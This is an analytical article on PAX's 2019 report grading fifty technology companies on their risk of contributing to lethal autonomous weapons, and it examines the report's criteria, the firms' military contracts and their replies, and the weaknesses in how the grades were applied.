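# PAX's 2019 report "Don't Be Evil?" and its ranking of technology firms on autonomous weapons

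## Why a peace organisation graded technology firms in 2019

In August 2019 the Dutch peace organisation PAX published *Don't be evil?*, a report by Frank Slijper, Alice Beck, Daan Kayser and Maaike Beenes. It assessed the risk that 50 technology companies in 12 countries would contribute to lethal autonomous weapons, which campaigners call killer robots. PAX found that seven firms showed "best practice", 22 were of "medium concern" and 21, including Amazon and Microsoft, were of "high concern", according to its press release, *Major Tech Companies may be putting world at risk from Killer Robots*.

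### What PAX means by a lethal autonomous weapon

PAX defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack individual targets without meaningful human control. Slijper, Beck and Kayser (2019), in *State of AI*, added that a tank, a fighter jet or a ship could have this function. An ordinary armed drone does not meet the definition, because a remote operator picks the target and fires. An aircraft that takes off, navigates and refuels by itself is also excluded, as long as a person decides what it attacks.

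Much then depends on what "meaningful human control" means. In its undated information booklet *Killer Robots*, PAX asks for an operator who knows enough about the situation on the ground, and has enough time, to make a considered legal and ethical judgement. Someone who clicks "approve" on a rapid stream of machine suggestions would presumably not meet that standard. But PAX also lists as open questions what level of control a weapon needs and how to ensure that control is effective. The US Department of Defense used its own phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", in a 2012 directive, and Slijper and colleagues complain that the department never defined it.

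Some existing weapons are hard to classify as autonomous or not. The Harpy, an Israeli missile, can circle for up to nine hours searching for radar signals, then dive into the emitter and explode. The SGR-A1, a sentry gun that South Korea operated along its northern border, had both a supervised and an unsupervised mode. PAX treats the two as precursors of the weapons it wants to ban. Russell (2022), a computer scientist at Berkeley, used a plainer definition that covers any weapon that, once activated, can attack objects and people without further human intervention. He concluded that such weapons already existed and were in use in some conflicts. Whether a treaty would prevent a new weapon or take an existing one away from armies depends a good deal on the definition its drafters choose.

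### The case for a ban and the case against

PAX argues that a machine does not understand the value of a human life, so leaving the decision to kill to an algorithm violates human dignity. This ethical objection would apply even if the machine never made a mistake.

PAX's legal objection rests partly on its doubt that a machine could follow two rules of international humanitarian law, the law of war. An attacker must distinguish civilians from combatants, and must weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. A man with a rifle may be a soldier, a shepherd guarding his animals, or a wedding guest carrying it for ceremony. Better image recognition might help with some of these cases, but it would help less with the second rule, proportionality, where the judgement depends on the context of each attack. It is also unclear whether the manufacturer, the developer or the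 commander should answer for a machine's mistakes. The United States took nearly the opposite view at the UN in April 2018, arguing that advances in autonomy and machine learning could improve compliance with both rules.

The security concerns are about how many autonomous weapons there could be and how fast they would act. Slijper (2019) pointed out in *Slippery Slope*, PAX's report on the arms industry, that these weapons, unlike nuclear ones, need no raw material that is hard to obtain, so they could become cheap and spread to criminals and warlords. Slijper also drew on Russell's argument that if no weapon needs its own human supervisor, a handful of people can launch as many as they can buy. Opposing systems might also react to each other faster than any officer could intervene. PAX argues that governments might go to war more readily because fewer of their own soldiers would die, which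 supporters consider an advantage of the weapons.

Amir Husain and Wendy Anderson of SparkCognition, an American AI company, argued against a ban, saying that nobody could enforce it and that the United States would lose its lead. Kendall (2026), in *Frank Kendall on the trouble with banning autonomous weapons*, also raised the problem of enforcement, arguing that arms control has to be enforceable to mean anything and that there is no workable line between the systems armies already have and those a treaty would forbid. Kendall, a former US Air Force secretary and a human rights attorney, gave the example of an autonomous air defence system, which is defensive in the ordinary sense but can still shoot at an airliner.

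PAX answers that treaties against chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions have prevented their widespread use, and that states banned blinding lasers before anyone had deployed them in war. These precedents show that a ban can come early and can leave civilian industry alone, as the chemical treaty does, but they help less with Kendall's problem. An inspector can find a landmine or a store of nerve agent, whereas a sentry gun with two modes looks the same in both. A treaty on autonomy would therefore have to depend more on stigma and on the honesty of those who build and operate the weapons.

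People who argue for protecting America's lead assume that rivals would carry on regardless. The evidence from China is mixed. Slijper listed it among the 29 states that had called for a ban by November 2019, but Human Rights Watch named it among the countries investing heavily in weapons with less and less human control. Slijper and colleagues thought governments should work out how to prevent an arms race instead of how to win it. They argued that a race leaves little time to think about long-term effects. They described the danger fairly, but this will not persuade a government that expects its rivals to cheat, so the dispute depends on whether a ban could be enforced.

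### PAX, the Campaign and the talks in Geneva

PAX had worked on disarmament before it took up autonomous weapons. It took part in the processes that led to the treaties on landmines (1997), cluster munitions (2008) and nuclear weapons (2017), and it also studies the links between banks and arms producers. It co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of civil society groups seeking a treaty against lethal autonomous weapons, and sits on its steering committee. The coalition formed in October 2012 and launched publicly in April 2013. Human Rights Watch, which coordinated it, counted 88 member organisations in 50 countries around the start of 2019. By November, Slijper put the figure at 129 in 60 countries.

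The Campaign focused mainly on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN arms treaty whose member states meet in Geneva. They held their first informal meeting on autonomous weapons in 2014 and later set up a group of governmental experts. Progress was slow. For example, the group had to cancel its first meeting, due in August 2017, because a few states had not paid their contributions.

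The larger obstacle was the rule that a single country could block a decision. In November 2018, Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a binding instrument to secure meaningful human control over how weapons select and attack targets. According to Human Rights Watch, most states at the meeting wanted formal negotiations. Russia blocked them and also had the time for talks in 2019 reduced. Israel, South Korea and the United States also said they would not support a new treaty. So when PAX published its ranking in August 2019, the talks had no mandate to negotiate a treaty and no deadline for producing one.

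Public opinion gave the campaigners some encouragement. In a December 2018 Ipsos poll across 26 countries, 61 per cent of respondents opposed weapons that could select and attack targets without human intervention, and 22 per cent supported them. The Campaign paid for the poll, but the question was fairly neutral. A majority opposed the weapons even in the United States and Russia, whose governments resisted a treaty.

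Human Rights Watch concluded that supporters of a ban should seek a treaty outside the CCW, as like-minded states had done for landmines and cluster munitions. PAX's approach to companies was another way to make progress while diplomatic talks were stalled.

### From appeals to governments to promises by firms

Clearpath Robotics, a 56-employee Canadian maker of unmanned vehicles, had already made such a promise. On 13 August 2014 it declared that it would not build armed robots that take humans out of the loop. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots published the statement in full in *Company pledges it won't develop killer robots* (2014), and believed that no company had made such a declaration before. The pledge risked losing Clearpath business, since its clients included the Canadian and US defence departments. Ryan Gariepy, the co-founder who drafted the letter, wrote that the firm would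 continue to supply autonomous systems to armed forces, especially for logistics, reconnaissance, and search and rescue. He conceded that a computer might be less prone than a soldier to rash decisions under fire, but judged that the harm from armed autonomous robots would outweigh the benefit.

In July 2015, researchers released an open letter at an AI conference in Buenos Aires, calling for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The signatories compared themselves with the chemists and biologists who had backed the bans on chemical and biological weapons. The Future of Life Institute (2015), an American non-profit that hosted the letter, counted 20,171 signatures, 2,981 of them from researchers in AI and robotics.

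In August 2017, Clearpath Robotics (2017) announced that 116 company founders from 26 countries had urged the UN to ban the weapons. Gariepy was the first to sign, and Elon Musk was among the others. The letter itself, *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, is milder. The founders warned of a "third revolution in warfare" and implored governments to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers", but they did not use the word "ban". They offered the diplomats technical advice but made no promises about their own products.

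In July 2018, the Future of Life Institute (2018) announced a pledge by more than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals, including the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. In the *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge*, they called for international laws and, since there were none, promised not to help develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons, or to support anyone who did. By September 2019, more than 240 companies and organisations had signed. Such a pledge informs outsiders only about those who choose to sign it, but a survey could put the question to firms that had kept quiet.

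### Project Maven and Google's weapons clause

Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense launched in April 2017, made the question urgent for the large technology companies. The military was collecting far more drone and other surveillance video than its analysts could watch, and wanted computer-vision software to help them review it. Google was one of the contractors.

In April 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw from the project, arguing that "Google should not be in the business of war". Google then said it would not renew the contract. The project continued without Google, and Slijper and colleagues named Clarifai, Amazon and Microsoft as companies still collaborating on it in 2019.

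Maven was not a lethal autonomous weapon by PAX's definition, since it sorted video for human analysts. But Kayser and Beck wrote in *Don't Be Evil* (Clingendael Spectator, 2019) that this sort of software could provide the basis for automatic targeting. Such technology is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications. Software that recognises vehicles in video can be used in traffic management, intelligence analysis or missile targeting. The engineers who write it may not know which, so a firm could contribute to an autonomous weapon without deciding to build one.

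In June 2018, after the protest, Google published its AI Principles, which included a pledge to keep its AI out of weapons, and out of any other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or "directly facilitate" their injury. PAX used this clause as its leading example of best practice. The title of its report also alludes to Google, whose official motto was once "Don't be evil", according to the Arms Control Association's *Few Tech Firms Limit Autonomous Weapons*. Google repeated its position on weapons when PAX surveyed it, but dropped the clause in 2025.

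The wording only loosely matches PAX's concern. It covers every weapon, including those fired by a human, which is far more than PAX asked for, but it does not mention autonomy or human control. Much also depends on the meaning of "principal purpose" and "directly". An army might use a general cloud service for violence without injury being the service's principal purpose. The clause might not even have ruled out Maven, where several people stood between the software and any strike.

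### A series of four reports

*Don't be evil?* is part of Reprogramming War, a PAX project with four planned reports on those who might help develop autonomous weapons: states, technology firms, arms producers, and universities and research institutes. The first report, *State of AI*, came out in April 2019 and covered seven countries that were investing in military AI. *Slippery Slope* followed the technology report in November and graded fifty arms producers in much the same way.

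"Don't Be Evil?" explains why PAX gave technology firms their own report. States used to commission weapons from the arms industry, but much of the expertise in AI lay with technology firms. So in 2015 the Pentagon set up a liaison office to contract with them, and in 2018 it made the office permanent. PAX still thought that governments should lead the way to a ban on autonomous weapons, but also that the companies with the expertise could help keep the weapons from being built.

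PAX said it produced the report to inform the debate with facts and to encourage companies to publish clear policies on what they would and would not do in military AI. It did not ask them to refuse military customers. PAX does not object to armies using robots for transport, for instance, and Clearpath had kept its defence contracts while ruling out one kind of product. PAX wanted the other firms to publish a similar commitment.

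## How PAX chose, questioned and graded the fifty firms

PAX selected fifty companies that had actual or potential links to the military and worked on technology that an autonomous weapon could use. It researched them in public sources, sent each one a questionnaire, and graded them on its findings and their replies. PAX cautioned in *Don't be evil?* that its list was not exhaustive, that it had only public data to work with, and that a listed company was not necessarily building such weapons.

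### Choosing the companies

PAX looked at six areas: big tech, hardware, AI software and system integration, pattern recognition, autonomous and swarming aerial systems, and ground robots. Apart from "big tech", which describes a company's size, these correspond roughly to the parts of an autonomous weapon, which needs a vehicle, chips, software to recognise a target, and software to connect that recognition to the steering and the trigger. Companies with mostly civilian customers make many of these parts.

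Gronlund's *New Report* (2019), written for the Future of Life Institute, includes an alphabetical chart of the fifty firms with each one's headquarters, technology, military or security projects, and grade. The chart misspells the Belarusian company Synesis as "Synthesis", but the number of firms in each grade matches PAX's totals. Twenty firms were American, nine Chinese, six Israeli, four British, three French and two South Korean. Canada, Germany, Japan, Russia, Belarus and Taiwan had one each.

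The firms' links to the military ranged from obvious to faint. The American company Anduril had built Lattice, a system that gives soldiers a view of the front line and can identify targets and direct unmanned vehicles into combat. The Israeli company Innoviz makes laser-based radar for cars. Its founders came from an elite technological unit of the Israeli army, but Gronlund noted that the company did not appear to be developing anything military.

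Because PAX picked companies for these links, its results cannot be used to estimate how the technology industry behaves. The 21 firms of high concern make up 42 per cent of PAX's list, but nobody knows what their share would be in a random sample. The list also omits Clearpath Robotics, whose 2014 pledge was the kind of statement PAX wanted. If PAX had included Clearpath, the top grade would presumably have had eight companies.

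### Questioning them

The questionnaire covered the company's awareness of the issue, its official position on autonomous weapons, and its policy for keeping its technology out of them. When Slijper surveyed arms producers three months later, he began with a more direct question, whether the company was researching, developing or producing lethal autonomous weapons "or key components thereof". Companies could answer yes, no or "prefer not to answer".

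Components matter even more for technology firms, because few of them would build a whole weapon. IBM told PAX that it was not currently developing lethal autonomous weapons. A company could truthfully say this while selling chips or image recognition to another company that was developing them.

PAX said that Amazon, Microsoft, Anduril, Palantir, the American image-recognition company Clarifai and the Canadian drone company AerialX had not replied to "numerous requests" to define their position. When a company did reply, PAX had to judge whether the answer was meaningful.

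### Three criteria and three grades

PAX graded the companies on three criteria:

- whether the company was developing technology that could be relevant to lethal autonomous weapons
- whether it worked on relevant military projects
- whether it had committed to not contributing to the development of these weapons

PAX had chosen the companies for their technology, so nearly all of them met the first criterion, and their grades depended mainly on the other two. The key to PAX's table of companies states these two as the following rule about military or security work and the company's answer.

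| Military or security work on relevant technology | Company explained how it keeps its technology out of autonomous weapons | Company said it was not working on them | Company gave no meaningful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Best practice | Medium concern | High concern |
| None known | Best practice | Not defined | Medium concern |

The key has no grade for a company that has no known military work and says it is not involved. Percepto, an Israeli maker of patrol drones for industrial sites, came close to this description. It told PAX that lethal weapons were "completely out of the scope of our work", and Gronlund listed no military or security project for it. PAX graded it medium concern, the same as a company that had not answered.

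A larger problem is that PAX defined "high concern" in two ways. In the report's summary and press release, a company is of high concern if it develops relevant technology, works on military projects and has not committed to staying out of autonomous weapons. In the key to the table, a company is of high concern if it does military or security work on relevant technology and gave no meaningful answer to PAX's survey. Most companies get the same grade either way, because a company that ignores a survey seldom has a published commitment. The two definitions give different grades when a company answers without making a commitment.

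IBM answered PAX by saying that it was not currently developing autonomous weapons, but it made no commitment about the future. It had built supercomputers for nuclear weapons research, was working on military intelligence software for the US Marine Corps, and had bid for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract, but did not qualify. IBM should have been of high concern under the definition in the summary, because it had relevant technology, military projects and no commitment. PAX rated it "medium", so it must have followed the key, which put IBM in that category because it had answered. The press release's subheading paired IBM with Google as two companies that "aren't building" the weapons, although Google had a published policy and IBM had sent only a denial.

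The choice of definition would affect other companies too. Five of the 22 medium-concern firms are listed under military or security projects in Gronlund's chart: IBM, Siemens, Neurala, the Israeli drone maker Airobotics and the French company Dibotics. If none of their statements counted as a commitment, the summary's definition would make all five high-concern, raising the total in that group from 21 to 26. Slijper later joined the two conditions for arms producers, so a company was of high concern if it appeared to have no policy and gave no meaningful reply. That wording would leave IBM at "medium", but it is hard to see why a bare denial should protect a company from the lowest grade when PAX wanted to obtain public policies.

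### Companies with surprising grades

Neurala, an American AI company, sold target identification software for military drones, and the US Air Force was one of its clients. PAX graded it medium. Neurala should have been of high concern under the definition in the summary, unless it had made a commitment. The medium grade was right under the key only if Neurala had told PAX that it was not working on autonomous weapons, and Gronlund quoted no reply from the company.

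Neurala may have sent a denial that Gronlund left out. Its chief executive's signature on the founders' 2017 letter to the UN may also have helped. The founder of Dibotics had signed the letter too. Dibotics makes software for autonomous navigation and had support from Generate, a programme for French defence start-ups. It was also rated of medium concern, and Gronlund quoted no survey reply from it either. PAX may have treated the signatures as a kind of answer. If so, it was generous, because the letter committed its signatories to nothing, and signing it doesn't count in a firm's favour under either definition.

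PAX graded General Robotics best practice. The Israeli company supplies robots to counter-terrorist units and developed Dogo, a remotely controlled machine that Gronlund described as reputedly the first tactical combat robot designed from the start to carry a weapon. The chief executive told PAX that the company's position was not to allow lethal autonomous weapons without human supervision and a "human final active decision". The grade is consistent with PAX's definition of the problem, because a remotely operated gun is not an autonomous weapon and the company had explained who would make the decision to fire. But the grades do not measure how peaceful a company is, and General Robotics, which sells armed robots, got a better grade than Apple, for which Gronlund listed no military project.

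Hivemapper's top grade is the hardest to justify. The American company's software turns video footage into detailed three-dimensional maps and detects changes in them, and Gronlund noted that an air force might use it to model bombing. Its chief executive replied that "we absolutely want to see a world where humans are in control" of lethal decisions, but this did not commit Hivemapper to any limits on what it would sell or to whom. The chief executive had also signed the 2015 open letter calling for a ban, but PAX's standard required a company to explain how it kept its technology out of autonomous weapons.

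Siemens gave a fuller answer than Hivemapper but got a lower grade. It had worked with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on a design programme. It told PAX that it was not active in autonomous weapons, and that it carried out "heightened due diligence" where its components, technology or financing might serve a military purpose. It also promised to publish principles for responsible AI later in 2019. This fell short of a specific policy on autonomous weapons, so "medium" was a reasonable grade, but it is hard to find a standard that would justify it and also rate Hivemapper "best practice".

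### Police work

The key refers to "military or security" work, whereas the criterion in the summary mentions only military projects. The difference matters for companies whose main state customer is the police. PAX rated SenseTime and Yitu, two Chinese facial recognition companies, as high concern, and the projects Gronlund listed for them were police work. Police departments in China used SenseTime's systems to analyse video and make arrests. Synesis, also rated high concern, had developed a video analytics platform that law enforcement used in Belarus, Russia, Kazakhstan and Azerbaijan.

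Such work is worth including because a system that finds a particular face in a crowd performs part of the task of selecting an individual target, and the software is much the same whether a police officer or a missile acts on the result. Slijper warned that small, cheap drones with facial recognition might make anonymous political murder possible, and pointed out that the Turkish company STM was adding facial recognition to its Kargu, an armed drone that flies into its target.

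But PAX may not have applied the standard evenly. Megvii, a Chinese competitor of SenseTime, reportedly used face scans from a Ministry of Public Security database covering nearly every Chinese citizen, and openly said it wanted to help the police analyse people and vehicles. PAX graded it medium. Under PAX's key, a company doing security work on relevant technology could be graded medium only if it said it was not working on autonomous weapons, and Gronlund quoted no such statement from Megvii. If PAX had decided that Megvii's police work did not count as security work, it should have decided the same about Yitu's.

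### Silence, secrecy and untested promises

A company that did not answer could move from "medium" to "high" without PAX learning anything new about its products. Companies may ignore a questionnaire from a foreign peace organisation for reasons that don't show whether they are helping to build an autonomous weapon. The email may go to the wrong department, the lawyers may object, the company may have a rule against answering surveys, or a contractor may be unable to discuss classified work.

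PAX had little choice but to take silence into account. Only a company knows what it would refuse to sell, and if PAX ignored unanswered questions, no company with something to hide would answer. A company already determined to stay out of autonomous weapons could have said so in a paragraph. Repeated silence from a company like Palantir, which won a US Army contract worth more than $800 million for a battlefield data system in March 2019, is a fair reason for concern. But it is weaker evidence than PAX implied when it claimed, in the title of its press release, that major technology companies "may be putting world at risk".

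PAX could only count military work that it could find, so a company whose contracts were secret might be treated as having none. It rated 13 of the 20 American companies as being of high concern, but only two of the nine Chinese ones. Part of that gap may be real, since the Pentagon was openly recruiting American technology firms and many of them were keen to work with it. But Slijper found in the later survey that Western arms producers published plenty of information, while Chinese ones were particularly difficult to assess. Emails to the public addresses of four of the largest Chinese arms producers bounced. If Chinese technology firms were also harder to assess, the grades are biased against companies in countries where journalists can read government contracts. They are therefore not a reliable comparison of what American and Chinese companies actually do.

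The top grade had a different weakness, because PAX relied on what companies told it about their policies and did not audit them. Google replied that it had set up a formal review structure and conducted more than 100 reviews of projects, products and deals, but these reviews were internal. VisionLabs, a Russian facial recognition company, replied that its contracts prohibited military use and that it monitored what its partners built. Arbe Robotics, an Israeli company that had moved from military work to cars, told PAX that it "will sign" agreements in which customers confirm that they are not using its technology for military purposes. Outsiders could not check any of these statements without seeing the reviews or the contracts.

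Some of the promises would also be weak even if the companies kept them. Animal Dynamics, a British maker of unmanned aircraft, said it would not weaponise its products. It had developed one of its drones with money from the UK government's defence laboratory, and had acquired software that let the drone fly in a swarm. A customer could add a weapon later without the company breaking its promise.

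PAX recommended stricter measures than it required for "best practice". Its *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and the tech sector*, a blog post about the report, recommends that a company have an ethics committee assess each project, examine the possible uses of all the technology it develops, and put a clause in its contracts forbidding use in lethal autonomous weapons. Google's reviews resemble the first two measures, and VisionLabs's contracts resemble the third. SoftBank, the Japanese owner of the robot maker Boston Dynamics, told PAX that it had no weapons business and did not intend to develop technology for military use, but the statement PAX published includes no such procedure. Requiring at least one of these measures for "best practice" would have given PAX a clearer reason to separate Google from Hivemapper.

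Even an unaudited policy has some value. Employees can quote it when they object to a project, and journalists can compare it with the contracts a company signs later. A company that wants to abandon a published promise must withdraw it publicly or risk being caught breaking it. For PAX's purposes, a stated policy is therefore better than silence, but it cannot prove what the company is doing when PAX grades it.

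PAX sorted the companies into three groups and did not order them within each group, though it described the exercise as a ranking and its web page for the report says it ranked companies from low to high risk. Amazon is in the same group as Montvieux, a British company developing a military decision-making tool with government funding. PAX did not try to establish which of the two was more likely to contribute to an autonomous weapon, or how much difference its contribution would make. Gronlund listed no military or security project for 17 of the 22 companies in the middle group, "medium concern". That group includes both IBM, whose military work PAX knew a good deal about, and Apple, for which it had no such information.

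## The grades, the military contracts and the companies' replies

Most of the companies that PAX graded "high concern" had military contracts, some very large, but few of those contracts were for a weapon that picks its own targets. Gronlund gives the fifty grades as follows.

| Country | Best practice (7) | Medium concern (22) | High concern (21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Google, Hivemapper | Apple, Facebook, IBM, Neurala, Orbital Insight | Airspace Systems, Amazon, Anduril, Citadel Defense, Clarifai, Corenova, Heron Systems, Intel, Microsoft, Oracle, Palantir, Shield AI, SparkCognition |
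| China | – | Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon, CloudWalk, DeepGlint, Megvii, Tencent | SenseTime, Yitu |
| Israel | Arbe Robotics, General Robotics | Airobotics, Innoviz, Percepto | Roboteam |
| United Kingdom | Animal Dynamics | Tharsus | Blue Bear Systems, Montvieux |
| France | – | Atos, Dibotics | EarthCube |
| South Korea | – | Naver, Samsung | – |
| Japan | SoftBank | – | – |
| Russia | VisionLabs | – | – |
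| Germany | – | Siemens | – |
| Taiwan | – | Taiwan Semiconductor | – |
| Canada | – | – | AerialX |
| Belarus | – | – | Synesis |

A company's technology does little to explain its grade. Facial recognition companies appear in all three columns, with VisionLabs in the first, CloudWalk and DeepGlint in the second, and Clarifai and Yitu in the third. Timing mattered for at least one company. Samsung has no military project in Gronlund's chart, but until 2014 it owned Samsung Techwin, the arms maker known for the sentry gun on South Korea's northern border.

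### One cloud contract, three grades

Five of the fifty companies had at some point been in the running for the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract, a $10 billion project to give the Pentagon a common cloud computing system, reaching from its headquarters to soldiers in the field. By August 2019 only Amazon and Microsoft were still competing for it. Oracle and IBM had bid but failed to qualify. Google had dropped out, according to an AFP story in The Times of Israel, *Amazon, Microsoft, Intel ‘putting world at risk of killer AI’*.

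PAX graded Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle high concern, IBM medium concern and Google best practice, so interest in JEDI alone cannot have determined the grades. The clearest comparison is between Oracle and IBM. Gronlund's evidence against Oracle is that it bid unsuccessfully for JEDI, advertised its products to "modern defense" customers and filed complaints about the bidding, partly because the Pentagon wanted a single supplier. IBM had a much longer military record, but it had at least sent PAX a denial, whereas Oracle gave no meaningful answer.

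PAX counted JEDI because of what the Pentagon wanted it for. Kayser and Beck, in the Clingendael Spectator, quoted the project's chief management officer as saying that it was "truly about increasing the lethality of our department". But an army can become more lethal in many ways while a person still chooses the targets. A military cloud could hold maintenance records and satellite images, and engineers could also use it to train software that recognises targets. A bid for JEDI therefore shows that a company was willing to provide the computing power for military AI, which is very different from building an autonomous weapon.

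### Amazon

Gronlund described Amazon as the likely winner of JEDI. The company already provided cloud services to the CIA, and it made drones and Rekognition, a facial recognition program that police forces used. The American Civil Liberties Union tested Rekognition on photographs of members of Congress and found that people of colour, who made up only about a fifth of the members, accounted for nearly 40 per cent of the false matches. Such errors would be far more serious in a weapon, but nobody had shown that Amazon was putting Rekognition into one.

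Amazon did not tell PAX its position on autonomous weapons. PAX wrote on its web page for the report that Amazon and Microsoft had "so far refused to say no to killer robots", which makes their failure to define a position sound more deliberate than the evidence shows. Still, Amazon had taken public positions on sensitive technology that conceded more than a statement on autonomous weapons would have. It had proposed guidelines for the responsible use of its technology, and in June 2019 Andy Jassy, the head of its cloud business, said he was open to federal regulation of facial recognition, according to the technology news site GeekWire.

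### Microsoft

The case against Microsoft rested on JEDI and on the HoloLens, augmented reality goggles that lay digital images over what the wearer sees. Microsoft had designed them for technicians, doctors and gamers. In November 2018, news broke that Microsoft had a $480 million contract to supply the US military with 100,000 headsets for training and combat. The contract's stated aim was to "increase lethality" by helping soldiers spot the enemy, make a decision and attack first.

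The HoloLens headset is odd evidence for autonomous weapons, because it helps a soldier see more but leaves the soldier to decide whether to shoot. The argument for concern has to be about speed and reuse. If software picks out the enemy and the wearer has only a second to respond, human judgement may not count for much, and the same software might later run on a machine with no wearer. The HoloLens is a good example of how a civilian product can end up on the battlefield, which is mainly what Kayser and Beck used it to show.

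Microsoft employees objected to both projects. Some addressed an open letter about the headset to the chief executive and the president. Employees also said that by bidding for JEDI, the executives were on track to betray the company's AI principles for short-term profit. Microsoft had set out those principles in its 2018 book *The Future Computed*, but Gronlund described the company's position on lethal autonomous weapons as unclear.

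Like Amazon, Microsoft was much more forthcoming about facial recognition. It was the first of the technology giants to call for regulation, and it had an advisory board on AI ethics called Aether. In April 2019 its president, Brad Smith, said the company had refused to sell the software to a Californian law enforcement agency that wanted to scan the face of anyone its officers pulled over. PAX could therefore fairly ask whether Microsoft would also refuse a sale if the customer planned to use its technology in a weapon.

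### Palantir and the data of the battlefield

Palantir sells software for combining and searching large amounts of data. In-Q-Tel, a venture capital organisation that the CIA supports, was an early backer. American intelligence agencies used Palantir's analysis tool, and police forces used its software to predict crime. In 2016 the company won a $222 million contract from Special Operations Command, and in March 2019 it won an Army contract worth more than $800 million for the Distributed Common Ground System (DCGS-A).

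DCGS-A was meant to help soldiers analyse a combat zone in real time. Whether it brings an army closer to autonomous weapons depends on what it shows them. It could strengthen human control by giving good analysis to the person who authorises an attack, or weaken it by recommending targets faster than anyone could check them. The contract alone does not show which kind of system Palantir was building, and Palantir did not explain, though it could have.

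Of the three large contractors, Palantir was the closest to combat, and its silence is the most worrying. Amazon and Microsoft sold most of their products to civilians and might have overlooked some of the military uses. Palantir very likely considered how soldiers would use a system designed for them.

### Anduril, Clarifai and Intel

Anduril had even less reason to be unaware of the question, since it worked on Project Maven and offered its support to the Pentagon's new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. One of its founders said its technology was in use at several military bases, at several places along the US border, and around other infrastructure he could not talk about. Its Lattice system could both find targets and direct unmanned vehicles, so only a human decision between those two steps would keep it outside PAX's definition of an autonomous weapon. PAX wanted to know whether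 Anduril would always insist on that decision, but Anduril did not define its position.

The evidence on Clarifai is weaker. Its work on Maven helped the military find objects in video, one task an autonomous weapon would have to perform. Clarifai did not define its position either.

Intel is among the 21 more because it did not answer PAX than because of its contracts. DARPA chose it in 2017 to work on HIVE, a computing platform for processing large amounts of data, and in 2018 Intel announced it would help develop design tools for modular electronics. It had also invested in drones and flight control. This is general hardware research, not closely connected to any weapon.

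Siemens had a similar record and got a medium grade. Besides its work with DARPA, it had won a $2.2 million military research contract in 2013, with Carnegie Mellon University and HRL Laboratories, to develop better intelligence tools. It differed from Intel in its reply to PAX, which was typical of companies graded medium in that it contained a denial and some general procedures but gave no policy on autonomous weapons.

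Airobotics told PAX that its drones had "nothing to do with weapons and related industries", but it had announced a Homeland Security and Defense division in 2017 and supplied patrol drones for border security. A more useful statement came from a co-founder, who had said that the company would not add weapons to its drones.

### The drone that chooses its target

AerialX, a small company in Vancouver, had a product much closer to what PAX feared. Its DroneBullet destroys other drones by crashing into them. According to Hughes's report for the defence publisher Janes, *AerialX unveils intuitive CUAS development*, it weighs 910 grams, has a range of 3 kilometres and can fly for 10 minutes. It can reach 300 kilometres an hour in a dive. The company's chief executive, Noam Kenig, called it "a hybrid between a missile and a quadcopter", because it approaches at high speed but can also stop, land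 or attack from below.

A camera in the DroneBullet's nose feeds an onboard machine vision system, which can identify and track a drone and then engage it, or decline to, without an operator steering it. Kayser and Beck explained that the system compares what it sees with an approved set of targets. They thought it was not difficult to imagine the same technology with a different target library, and reported that AerialX was modifying the DroneBullet into a warhead-carrying loitering munition, a weapon that waits in the air until it finds something to attack.

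PAX had good grounds for giving AerialX its lowest grade, and the warhead is much better evidence for it than the imagined change of targets. Recognising a drone against the sky is far easier than telling a fighter from a farmer in a village, so a new target library alone would hardly turn the DroneBullet into a weapon against people. Although many loitering munitions have an operator who confirms the target, AerialX was adding an explosive to a machine that could already select and attack something by itself, and it would not say what limits it had set.

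Two American companies on the list also made autonomous defences against drones. Airspace Systems worked with the Department of Defense on an interceptor that captures intruding drones, and Citadel Defense sold a system called Titan to protect soldiers from them. These products also choose their own targets, but the targets are machines. The evidence elsewhere in the "high" group is mostly about research or support. Blue Bear Systems led a consortium with a £2.5 million British contract for drone swarms. Shield AI's Nova searches buildings and sends back video and maps. Heron Systems offered testing and simulation. Corenova's work with DARPA aimed to let unmanned missions run without human control. This comes closer to PAX's concern, though such missions need not include an attack.

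### What the best answers promised

In its press release, PAX gave four of its seven "best practice" companies as good examples: Google, VisionLabs, SoftBank and Animal Dynamics. It left out the other three, including Arbe Robotics. Arbe and the four named companies had promised quite different things.

VisionLabs had the strongest wording because its contracts banned military use. Such a clause binds the customer as well as the seller and gives the seller a legal reason to end the deal. But VisionLabs gave up little by adding it, since its main software helped businesses verify customers from photographs and its partners included more than ten banks in Russia and neighbouring countries. Its answer also did not mention the police, who were more likely than the military to buy facial recognition.

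Google's internal reviewers considered how bad a project's worst outcome could be, how good its best outcome could be, and how likely each was. This leaves more to their discretion than a contract clause does, and a review committee can approve a profitable exception. But Google had already given up some military business by leaving Maven, which makes its answer more credible than a promise from a company with no military customers to lose.

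Animal Dynamics, a spin-out from Oxford University's zoology department, said that its charter and its relationship with the university prevented it from weaponising its products. Such a commitment should be harder to drop than an executive's personal assurance, and it mattered commercially because armed forces had shown interest in Stork, the company's self-guiding paraglider. Alex Caccia, the chief executive, told PAX that trying to halt the technical development of autonomy was "futile", but that laws against its harmful uses, which PAX also wanted, were urgent.

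As of August 2019, Arbe Robotics had promised to sign customer agreements that would give it roughly the same protection as VisionLabs had, but it had not yet done so.

SoftBank's general statement was the most sweeping of the five but also the weakest. Taken literally, avoiding all technologies that "could be used for military purposes" would rule out much of robotics, since a robot that can walk over rubble is useful to both a rescue team and an army. SoftBank had itself bought two robot makers with DARPA connections, Boston Dynamics and Schaft. SoftBank presumably meant something narrower, but it did not specify what.

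### The executives' defence of military work

Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chief executive, argued that the United States would be in trouble if its big technology companies refused to work with the Department of Defense. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, defended the HoloLens contract in February 2019 by saying that the company would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedoms. Smith had written in October 2018 that Microsoft would have less influence on the debate about how armed forces should use new technology if it left the military market.

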